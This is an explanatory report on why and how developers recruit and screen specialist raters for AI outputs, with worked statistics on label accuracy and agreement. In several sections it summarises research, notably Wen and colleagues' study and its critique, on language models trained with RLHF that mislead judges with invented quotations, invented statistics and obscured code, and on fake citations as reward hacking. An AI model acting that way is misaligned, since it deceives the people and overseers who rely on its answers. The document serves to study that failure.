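# Recruiting and screening raters for expert-level AI outputs

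## What do raters of AI outputs do, and why does their knowledge matter?

AI developers pay raters to judge what AI systems write. Raters compare answers, mark them against lists of requirements, and sometimes write those lists. Developers use the judgments to train language models (programs that produce text by predicting which words come next) and to measure how good a finished model is. Almost any careful reader can judge answers to everyday requests, but in graduate-level science, medicine, law and finance, people without training in the field often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Since 2023 developers have therefore hired people with degrees, licences or work experience in the relevant fields, mostly through companies that recruit specialists and sell their judgments.

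Some training needs no rater because a computer can mark the output, either by comparing it with a single correct answer or by running a test. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), who built the *ProfBench* test set of professional tasks at the chip company NVIDIA, point out that few tasks can be marked this way. An investment memo or a multi-page scientific report has no single correct answer, so somebody has to judge it.

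### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In one ProfBench task, a chemist slowly adds sodium hydroxide to a mixture of two weak acids, acetic and formic. Part of the task is to find the pH when the base has neutralized both acids, which is about 9.05. Suppose a model produces two equally tidy answers. Answer A gives 9.05. Answer B gives 7.0 and explains, in what sounds like school chemistry, that a neutralized solution is neutral. Answer B is wrong because the acetate and formate left behind take protons from the water, making the solution alkaline. The pH of this mixture passes 7 after about 119.4 mL of added base, just before the 120 mL needed for full neutralization.

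The rater sees the question with both answers side by side and says which is better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual scales. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no tie option. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice, recording the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A collection of these records is called preference data. Lambert notes that the chosen answer may be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one.

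Developers then use the records to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the score r. The standard version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No chemist reads those answers, so the raters' knowledge of weak acids can reach the language model only through the scores.

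Suppose the rater mistakenly picks answer B when the half-trained reward model already favors the right answer, with a score of 1 for A and 0 for B. The model then predicts a 73 percent chance that a rater will choose A. Each recorded choice shifts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer. A choice of A would shift them with a strength of 0.27, while a choice of B shifts them in the other direction with a strength of 0.73, so the mistaken label has almost three times the effect of a correct one. A single label matters little among many thousands, but collecting more labels does not help if the mistake is common. If 70 percent of raters choose pH 7 on pairs of this kind, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. These scores fully meet the reward model's training objective, which is to predict what raters will choose.

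Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much damage wrong labels do. Wu took a public collection of labeled conversations, reversed the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs, and trained two small reward models on the result. With a tenth of the labels reversed, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would catch. The margin between the scores of good and bad answers shrank faster, halving at about 16 percent wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger. Reversing 30 percent of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when the reversed pairs were those whose answers scored closest together, but left it largely intact when they were the clear-cut ones. Even with half the labels reversed, which makes them pure noise, longer answers tended to score higher.

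Wu used general conversation, not science questions, so the percentages do not carry over. But the finding about close pairs probably matters for specialist work, because two answers that differ in one number look much alike to anyone who cannot check it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) adds that raters disagree more on complex prompts and that reward models tend to memorize incorrect labels.

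*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that human evaluators approved more of a language model's answers after RLHF, even though the model had become no better at the task. They also accepted more wrong answers as correct, often with complete confidence on a question-answering task. Correctness did rise when the experimenters trained with a better reward, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training procedure.

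### Writing the criteria in advance

*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes comparison and rubrics as the two dominant forms of human feedback in fields where a program cannot check the answer. A rubric is a list of separately checkable criteria that a good answer to one task must meet. For the acid mixture, one ProfBench criterion requires the response to give the pH at neutralization as 9.05, give or take 0.05, so Answer B fails it regardless of how well it is written.

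Wang and colleagues had the same specialist do every step of a task. The specialist wrote a question and 15 to 60 criteria for grading answers to it, justified each criterion and rated its importance, and then marked yes or no for whether each of three AI models' answers met it. This took 10 to 20 hours per task. Reviewers from the same field checked every step and sent back 41 percent of the criteria for improvement.

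Once the list exists, an AI grader (a language model used in place of a human rater) can apply it to any number of new answers. In a simple scheme, an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. If the pH counts for 5 points, the volume of base for 3 and the remaining concentrations for 2, answer A earns all 10 points and answer B, which gets only the pH wrong, earns 5. Developers can use this total as the reward in training, without building a reward model from comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did this in medicine and science with 7 to 20 weighted items per question. AI models wrote those items from reference answers (the answers treated as correct), because rubrics by human specialists were scarce. *JudgmentBench* notes that it is still an open question whether such rubrics are as informative as the ones experts write, especially in professions where the reference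 answers are disputed.

When raters grade with a rubric, the expert knowledge is needed mainly to write it. Lambert reprints instructions for writing science rubrics that require every item to be self-contained, so that a non-expert doesn't have to look anything up. Someone who knows no chemistry can then check whether an answer gives 9.05, as long as the rubric's author knew that 9.05 was correct. A rater who mistakenly prefers answer B spoils one record, whereas a rubric author who mistakenly writes 7.0 penalizes every correct answer scored with that rubric. Hiring experts to write rubrics is expensive, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, treats this cost as its fundamental limitation.

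### Who does the work

General crowdworkers take short tasks on online platforms, usually without any qualification in the subject. Their standard task is to compare two answers side by side and choose one. Wu gave this task to 50 people on one such platform, Prolific, and on some trials secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91 percent of 200 such trials. One praised the substituted text as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. Wu did not test specialists, who might also miss the swap, but the result suggests that people's judgments about unfamiliar text can be weakly held.

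Educated non-experts have a degree or comparable experience in a field other than the question's, like a physicist who judges an answer on contract law. Developers ask them to compare longer answers, look up facts and judge clarity. Their abilities also serve as a measure of difficulty. Wang and colleagues, for example, dismiss some questions in an earlier test set because a college graduate could answer them with a few simple internet searches.

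Paid expert raters have training or work experience in the field of the output they judge. Besides comparing answers, they write difficult questions and rubrics, and mark answers line by line. ProfBench relied on 38 expert raters in eight countries, all recruited by a vendor. On average, they had about five years of experience after their highest degree.

Benchmark validators look for errors and ambiguities in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers for measuring models. They do this by working through a question or inspecting its reference answer. ProfBench did something close to this when two more specialists in the same field marked 1,127 combinations of answer and criterion a second time. Expert raters and validators differ in the task they do, so a chemist may work as a rater on one project and as a validator on another.

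### Agreement and accuracy

A developer who buys judgments on hard questions seldom has the right answers to compare them with. The usual substitute is inter-rater agreement, or how often raters give the same judgment on the same item. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who click at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with O for the observed agreement and E for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

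κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each chooses the left-hand answer half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. The agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.5 × 0.5 for left plus 0.5 × 0.5 for right, or 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Many people regard values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

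Kappa is known to be low when one label dominates, even if raters usually agree. Suppose the same two raters mark 100 single answers as correct or incorrect, each marks 90 as correct, and they agree on 86. That is more raw agreement than before, but the agreement expected by chance is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa drops to 0.22. A very similar pattern appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists judged individual points in reviews of research papers. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether a point was correct for 85.8 percent of 908 items, yet kappa was 0.28. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.82 on the same data. A low kappa alone is therefore poor grounds for calling raters careless.

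A high kappa doesn't prove that raters know the subject either. If two raters both believe that neutralized means pH 7, they will pick the same wrong answer in every pair like the one about the weak acids. Over 100 such pairs, with the correct answer on the left in half of them, their kappa would be 1 and their label accuracy, the share of judgments that pick the better answer, would be zero.

Real groups can diverge in a similar way. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a study of how well people judge paraphrases, 50 non-experts agreed among themselves more closely (kappa 0.79) than five experts did (0.66), but agreement between the two groups was only 0.41. This shows that a group can agree internally and still differ consistently from specialists, though it doesn't show which group judged better, because paraphrase quality has no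 answer key. In ProfBench, specialists in the same field agreed very closely (kappa 0.912), but they were deciding whether an answer met a criterion already written down, and they could agree on that even if the criterion were mistaken.

### Evidence or preference

How much a rater's knowledge matters depends on what the rater is supposed to provide. On one view, a rating is evidence about a fact, such as whether the pH is 9.05, and its value depends on the rater's competence. On the other, a rating expresses a preference, so it matters whose preference it is.

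*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may give evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. They may exercise authority as a representative sample of the public. Or they may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne reads the 2022 work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT model in this last way; its raters were selected partly for their agreement with the researchers. Each role calls for different people. Coyne treats the correctness of a medication dose as a question of evidence about facts, for which developers should prefer raters with expertise and may exclude those without it. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on community standards, so a representative pool is the natural choice. Agreement statistics suit questions like the dose, where raters ought to converge, but not the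 views of a population, where the developer may need to record disagreement.

Adding more raters does not make up for a lack of competence in judging facts. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time.

The preference view has its own difficulty. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings express no real preference, because people asked for an opinion will give one whether or not they hold it. Removing the most inconsistent raters from one dataset reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. They are concerned with questions of value, but a non-expert comparing the two pH answers is in much the same position. That person has no view on the chemistry but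 must still choose a rating on an eight-point scale that does not allow ties, and the resulting record looks just like a chemist's. Repeating the question would expose a rater who guesses, but not one who consistently rewards the clearer explanation. As Ghafouri and colleagues observe, a rater can be perfectly consistent while judging something other than what the developer meant to ask.

Most answers involve both kinds of question. A reply about drug doses can be right or wrong and also brusque or kind, and a pharmacist has no special expertise in judging its kindness. Coyne therefore recommends that developers collect judgments on such qualities separately, from raters chosen for each. The reason to recruit experts is to judge the part of an answer that can be right or wrong.

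## What does non-expert failure on specialist questions imply for preference data?

The best-known figures on how non-experts handle specialist questions come from an exam, not a rating task. In November 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not settle them. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts answered 34 percent correctly, despite having free use of the web and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would give 25 percent. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after correcting for mistakes the experts identified in retrospect.

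These questions were written to be hard for non-experts, so 34 percent is probably near the bottom of what able non-experts would score on specialist material in general. Developers now usually report results on the 198-question Diamond subset, which keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts missed. Because of that selection, the full set compares experts and non-experts more fairly.

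Language models have since outscored the experts on GPQA. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39 percent when GPQA came out, against an expert baseline of 70 percent, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent two years later. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads the Diamond ranking on LLM Reference's *GPQA* page with 96.4 percent, from a run by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026.

An expert's disagreement with a model is harder to interpret when the model is right more often than the expert. Suppose a model is right on 92 percent of questions and an expert on 70 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Only the model is right on 27.6 percent of questions (0.92 × 0.30), and only the expert is right on 5.6 percent (0.08 × 0.70). When exactly one of them is right, the model is right about five times in six. That proportion is higher if both tend to fail on the same questions. Expert raters who reject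 an answer merely because it differs from their own will therefore usually be mistaken. Their judgment becomes valuable when they can identify an error in the answer.

### From answering to judging

GPQA measured how often people pick the right answer out of four. A rater who supplies preference data usually chooses between two answers that somebody else has written. A crude model connects the two tasks. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. On a four-option exam the score p is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

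k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

For the non-experts k is 0.09/0.75, or 0.12, and for the experts it is 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53. Now give the same person a pair with one right and one wrong answer. They choose correctly whenever they know, and half the time when they don't, so their label accuracy is

q = k + (1 − k)/2

This comes to 0.56 for non-experts and 0.77 for experts. An able non-expert would do only slightly better than chance after half an hour with a search engine.

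The model treats knowledge as all or nothing, which can understate a rater's ability. Someone who can always rule out two of the three wrong options scores 50 percent on the exam, and the formulas then predict a label accuracy of two in three. But that person would succeed five times in six when choosing between the right answer and a randomly drawn wrong option. However, a language model's wrong answers are seldom random and are likely to be the plausible ones.

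Developers can try to make up for weak raters by collecting several labels per pair and taking the majority. Count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. With n independent labels the total is n(2q − 1) on average, with a standard deviation of √(4nq(1 − q)). For the majority to be reliable, the average has to lie some chosen number of standard deviations, z, above zero, which requires

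n = z² × 4q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The fraction is about 68.4 for non-experts and 2.5 for experts, so a developer needs about 27 times as many labels from non-experts to reach any given level of reliability. A majority vote that is right 95 percent of the time requires roughly seven experts or 185 non-experts. The formula is an approximation for large panels, and in small ones it slightly underestimates how many non-experts are needed to match experts. A majority of 27 non-experts is right about 74 percent of the time, and matching a single expert's 77 percent takes about 37.

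The exchange rate of 27 also depends on the expert score used. With the corrected score of 74 percent, an expert's k rises to 0.65, and one expert label is equivalent to about 51 non-expert labels.

When a developer trains a reward model on the raw labels instead of majority votes, the best-fitting gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers is ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a label favors the right answer. This gap is 0.24 for non-expert labels and 1.19 for expert labels. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't widen it. The language model still learns in the right direction from non-experts, but the reward for being correct is small, and a modest preference for length or polish can outweigh it.

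### When raters err in the same direction

All of this assumes that raters who don't know the answer scatter their guesses. Experts may come close to that. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of explanatory reasoning in chemistry, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions without seeing the source papers. On the 414 questions that two or three chemists missed, those chemists chose different wrong options in 77.5 percent of cases. The chemists averaged 73.3 percent, and at least five of the eight chose the labeled answer on 94 percent of the questions. If each had an independent 73.3 percent chance on every question, at least five would be correct only about 86 percent of the time. The panel probably did better because its members had different specialties and covered gaps in one another's knowledge.

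Non-experts who compare AI outputs have less reason to scatter, because all of them can see which answer reads better. Suppose that raters who don't know the answer pick the more fluent wrong one with probability w, instead of tossing a coin. Label accuracy becomes

q = k + (1 − k)(1 − w)

and it drops below one half once w exceeds 1/(2(1 − k)). For the GPQA non-experts this happens at 0.57, so a mild common taste for the wrong answer is enough. For the experts it can't happen on an average question, since they know more than half the answers to begin with. The table gives the chance that the majority is right if every question is like the average one.

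| Raters | One label | Majority of 27 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts who guess evenly | 56% | 74% | 89% |
| Non-experts who lean 60 to 40 toward the wrong answer | 47% | 38% | 29% |
| Experts who guess evenly | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Experts who always pick the wrong answer when they don't know | 53% | 64% | 75% |

Collecting more labels per question improves accuracy when raters' errors are random, but when raters share an error, it makes a wrong majority more likely. Their close agreement then looks like a sign of quality. Questions also vary in difficulty, and on one that nobody in the pool can answer, experts are as prone to a shared bias as anyone else.

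Statistical methods that weight raters by estimated skill help mainly with random error. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) describes each rater by the same know-or-guess rule and infers their expertise from the labels alone while training a language model. On three sets of real crowd labels, with pools that mixed the most and least accurate workers, the method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 points; the alternatives included majority voting. It also held up in simulations where each rater consistently made one kind of mistake, but those raters did not share the same mistake. If most raters prefer the same wrong answer, a method that learns from the labels alone will probably give less weight to the few who know better, because they disagree with the majority.

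A medical experiment suggests that non-experts mark down inaccurate answers only slightly when the prose is clear. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 patient questions from an online health platform and asked four physicians to rate the answers' accuracy. The physicians' ratings put 44 percent of the answers in the low-accuracy group. Members of the public then read answers without being told who had written them. They scored the low-accuracy AI answers about as high as doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also found the AI answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate, with means of 4.53 and 4.56 out of 5 against 4.32 for the doctors. They rated accurate AI answers above the doctors', so they may have noticed some of the difference in quality.

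### An experiment on readers and programmers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested what happens when training rewards a model for answers that raters are likely to approve. The experimenters hired 45 people for a reading task and 20 for a programming task, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a ten-item trial, which left 35 readers and ten programmers. The readers were hired through the freelance platform Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each was given a passage, a question about it, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. The programmers, who were students of computer science or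 electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

The readers judged models trained with one of two reward models. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments on this task. The other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. For programs, Wen and colleagues noticed that their students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The table compares human judgments of the models before and after RLHF. A false positive is a wrong output that a person accepts, counted only on items that both versions got wrong.

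| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. Most judges, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors after the models were trained. This was true of 71 percent of readers with the task-specific reward, 76 percent of readers with the general reward, and 90 percent of programmers. The judges didn't put in less effort either, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

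On the reading task, readers made mistakes because the trained model invented quotations and statistics that they found authoritative, and because it argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that a student had written but only 26.8 percent of the full set. When the experimenters instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, false positives rose far less.

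The 58.5 percent figure is the most worrying for preference data because it corresponds to a label accuracy of 0.415, at which pooling more readers would tend to make the verdict worse. These readers, however, were competent people with too little time, not non-experts in the GPQA study's sense, and Wen and colleagues did not vary their ability. The experiment is therefore relevant to raters who cannot check what they judge, whether they lack training, time or something else.

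In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, December 2025), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged the training half of the experiment. They found that the original code cut each story to 482 tokens for the model being trained. By GPT-4o's assessment, this made 86 to 88 percent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions a model can't learn to answer correctly, so it has little to learn except how to sound convincing. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

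The critics then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1. They had the model reason in steps and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the misleading behavior disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

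The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but not the finding that time-pressed judges accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way. It also illustrates why a judge's knowledge matters. A reward model without the story is like a rater who doesn't know the chemistry, because both can assess only how an argument sounds. When the critics gave the reward model the story, training improved accuracy by more than 20 points. They also gave the story to the model being trained, however, so the gain may not be due to the better-informed judge alone.

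*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) makes a similar point about references. Raters can't tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced unless someone checks the references, and preference pipelines skip that expensive step.

### Is judging easier than answering?

Exam scores may underestimate or overestimate how accurately a rater labels answers, because the rater reads finished answers instead of producing one. A physicist who could not have worked out the pH of the acid mixture may still follow a worked solution and notice that one answer leaves out the reaction of acetate with water. But a worked solution may also persuade the physicist of a wrong answer.

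Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to separate these effects. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

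When people saw only the answer, they judged it correctly 53.8 percent of the time, close to the 56 percent that the know-or-guess model gives for GPQA's non-experts, although the problems and the people were different. A one-sided explanation raised accuracy to 58.3 percent, and both the full reasoning and the two-sided arguments raised it to 60.4 percent. With the one-sided explanation, people accepted more right answers (74.0 percent, up from 60.4 percent) but also more wrong ones (58.0 percent, up from 54.2 percent). With the two-sided arguments, they accepted the smallest share of wrong answers (46.9 percent) and still accepted more right ones (67.7 percent) than with the answer alone. Each group made only 200 judgments, so gaps of five or six points could well be chance.

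Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing, but the explanations in their study seem to have carried some information, since acceptance rose by almost 14 points for right answers and by less than four for wrong ones. The model that wrote them had not been trained to persuade these particular judges. In Wen's study, the model had been rewarded for persuasion, and its arguments did harm. Whether an argument helps a non-expert may therefore depend on how long the model has been trained on the approval of similar people.

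Knowing the subject made a large difference even without an explanation. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent for those who said they could not solve it.

### Which comparisons need a specialist?

Most of what people ask language models doesn't involve graduate-level science. Ghafouri and colleagues are critical of preference data in general, but they accept that ordinary rating works when one answer is clearly better and raters understand the criterion the same way.

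Even on hard questions, only some pairs require a rater to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a model is right 39 percent of the time, as GPT-4 was on GPQA, and its two answers to a question are independent, about 48 percent of pairs contain one of each. At 92 percent accuracy the share drops to about 15 percent, and it is lower still if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. In the remaining pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, and the rater chooses based on clarity, completeness or the quality of the reasoning. However, a strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to catch, so a developer may need fewer specialists but more skilled ones.

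*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measures how much the choice of rater alters real preference data. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. These are presumably the easier pairs, but experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels to 23.6 percent of them and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Even so, Jha got the same ranking of the six models from either group's labels. With ten models of similar spread, the order would change with a probability of 0.86.

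A developer who only wants to rank a few models may get by with crowdworkers. Reward-model training uses each label separately, so reversed pairs don't cancel out in the same way, though Jha conjectures this without testing it. The dataset also has no answer key, and the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time across the whole dataset. With only two experts per pair, we can't tell how often another two would have reversed the first two. Some of the 9.2 percent may therefore have little to do with expertise.

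Some comparisons are hard for everyone. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing compared AI-written research reports. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judges who are each right 70 percent of the time would also agree 58 percent of the time, if one report in each pair really was better and the judges erred independently. In that case, pooling the judgments of several experts would work well. If neither report was better, pooling would only produce a label that looks certain but reflects taste.

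Raters need training outside the sciences too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies meant to be supportive that experts in the field had classed as dismissive. In 48 percent of those conversations, at least one crowdworker read the reply as validating or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way. It took only one dissenting crowdworker for a conversation to count, but the contrast with the experts suggests that fluent expressions of sympathy can mislead untrained readers, much as fluent writing about chemistry can.

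### Hiring experts, helping non-experts, or asking something else

A developer whose raters cannot judge the facts can replace those raters. If non-experts' errors are random, an expert label is worth buying at up to about 27 times the price of a non-expert one. If non-experts tend to favor the same wrong answer, their labels cannot substitute for expert labels, however cheap they are, and the developer needs people who know the answer more often than not. But good prose can sway experts too. Shekar and colleagues report that experts also found AI answers more thorough and accurate than doctors' answers, and rated the AI answers higher when they did not know the source.

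Helping non-experts is cheaper than recruiting experts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a large preference collection, human annotators who used a language model for fact-checking and background knowledge produced better labels than annotators working alone. The advantage was greatest on objective tasks, where models with tools are good at verification. In the study by Palod and colleagues, two-sided arguments raised accuracy from 46.7 to 56.7 percent among participants who could not solve the problem. That is still below the accuracy the GPQA figures imply for a single expert.

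An AI assistant also introduces its own errors, and if it makes the same mistakes as the model being judged, every rater who uses it inherits them. The three AI graders that Jha tested agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. A non-expert using an AI assistant may therefore judge more like other non-experts than like a specialist.

The developer can also change the question the rater answers. A rater who cannot tell which chemistry answer is right may be able to check whether a cited paper exists, whether a program passes a given test, or whether an answer meets a rubric criterion that an expert wrote.

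The smallest change is to let raters say that they don't know. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey response patterns shift dramatically when people get that option. Under the know-or-guess model, a non-expert who abstained instead of guessing would label 12 percent of pairs, all of them correctly. The developer would need about eight attempts per usable label from non-experts and about two from experts, so the experts' advantage would shrink from a factor of 27 to between four and five. Real people are less aware of their limits than this requires. In Palod's experiment, participants who claimed to know the answer at once and saw no explanation still misjudged one AI answer in five.

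## How did rating move from general crowdworkers to credentialed specialists?

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had chosen the people who rated their models. OpenAI looked for raters who agreed with its researchers, and Anthropic looked for people who held interesting conversations with the model. Neither company tested raters for specialist knowledge.

### Rater selection in 2022

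OpenAI already knew that hired raters could differ widely from its own staff. In 2019 it had bought comparisons of short texts from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they and Scale's raters picked the same text out of four only 38 percent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 percent on summaries, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

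*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers wanted people who would notice harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model outputs by quality and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. These cutoffs were flexible, and the final choice was partly subjective.

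Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 37 percent had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. Most of the work probably didn't require a doctorate. Nearly half of the requests were for a piece of text, such as a story about a bear at the beach, and another 11 percent were for ideas. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, a priority it reversed for the final evaluations. Screening also didn't make raters more consistent with one another. The screened raters agreed among themselves 73 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a second group that OpenAI hired from the same sources without screening.

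Anthropic took a looser approach. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited most of their raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. Workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter workers by agreement, and when they later compared choices on 320 examples, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

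Anthropic chose everyday conversation because Bai and colleagues thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They wanted tasks to be "as intuitive and familiar as possible". They did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links. On a separate test, the reward model trained on these choices made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a thorough-sounding but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

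A year later, expectations of raters had hardly changed. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes suitable raters as well-educated people with excellent English.

### Three generations of NVIDIA data

Developers rarely disclose who rates their models, but NVIDIA has released several collections of ratings and described the raters. The first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), used about 200 raters in the United States, recruited through Scale AI. Candidates took an English assessment and then a training course, which ended with a test on 35 sample responses. The raters scored responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and at least two people reviewed each rating. One quality was complexity, meaning whether anyone with basic language skills could have written the response or only someone with deep expertise, but nobody had checked whether the raters had such expertise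 themselves.

The next collection, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 US raters and gathered at least three ratings per response. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.465. Clarifying the guidelines and removing untrustworthy raters raised it to 0.706, and dropping responses on which raters still disagreed widely raised it to 0.791. The final dataset excluded about half of all ratings. These procedures made general raters agree more closely but couldn't supply missing knowledge, and NVIDIA removed prompts containing program code because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them.

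The third collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), included code again and began requiring credentials. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) tasks needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of other languages needed fluency in them. Three to five people judged each pair of responses and gave a short justification. They could search the web but not use a language model.

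NVIDIA then trained reward models on the comparisons and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word, and JudgeBench has pairs of right and wrong answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The new models raised the best score from 70.1 to 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and from 64.3 to 73.7 percent on JudgeBench. Only part of this gain came from the new ratings, since the same starting model scored 77.3 and 68.6 percent after training on comparisons from the HelpSteer2 project.

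| Training data | Comparisons collected | Requirement for raters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No subject credential | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering work | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | Fluency | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | Varies by part | 79.9% | 73.7% |

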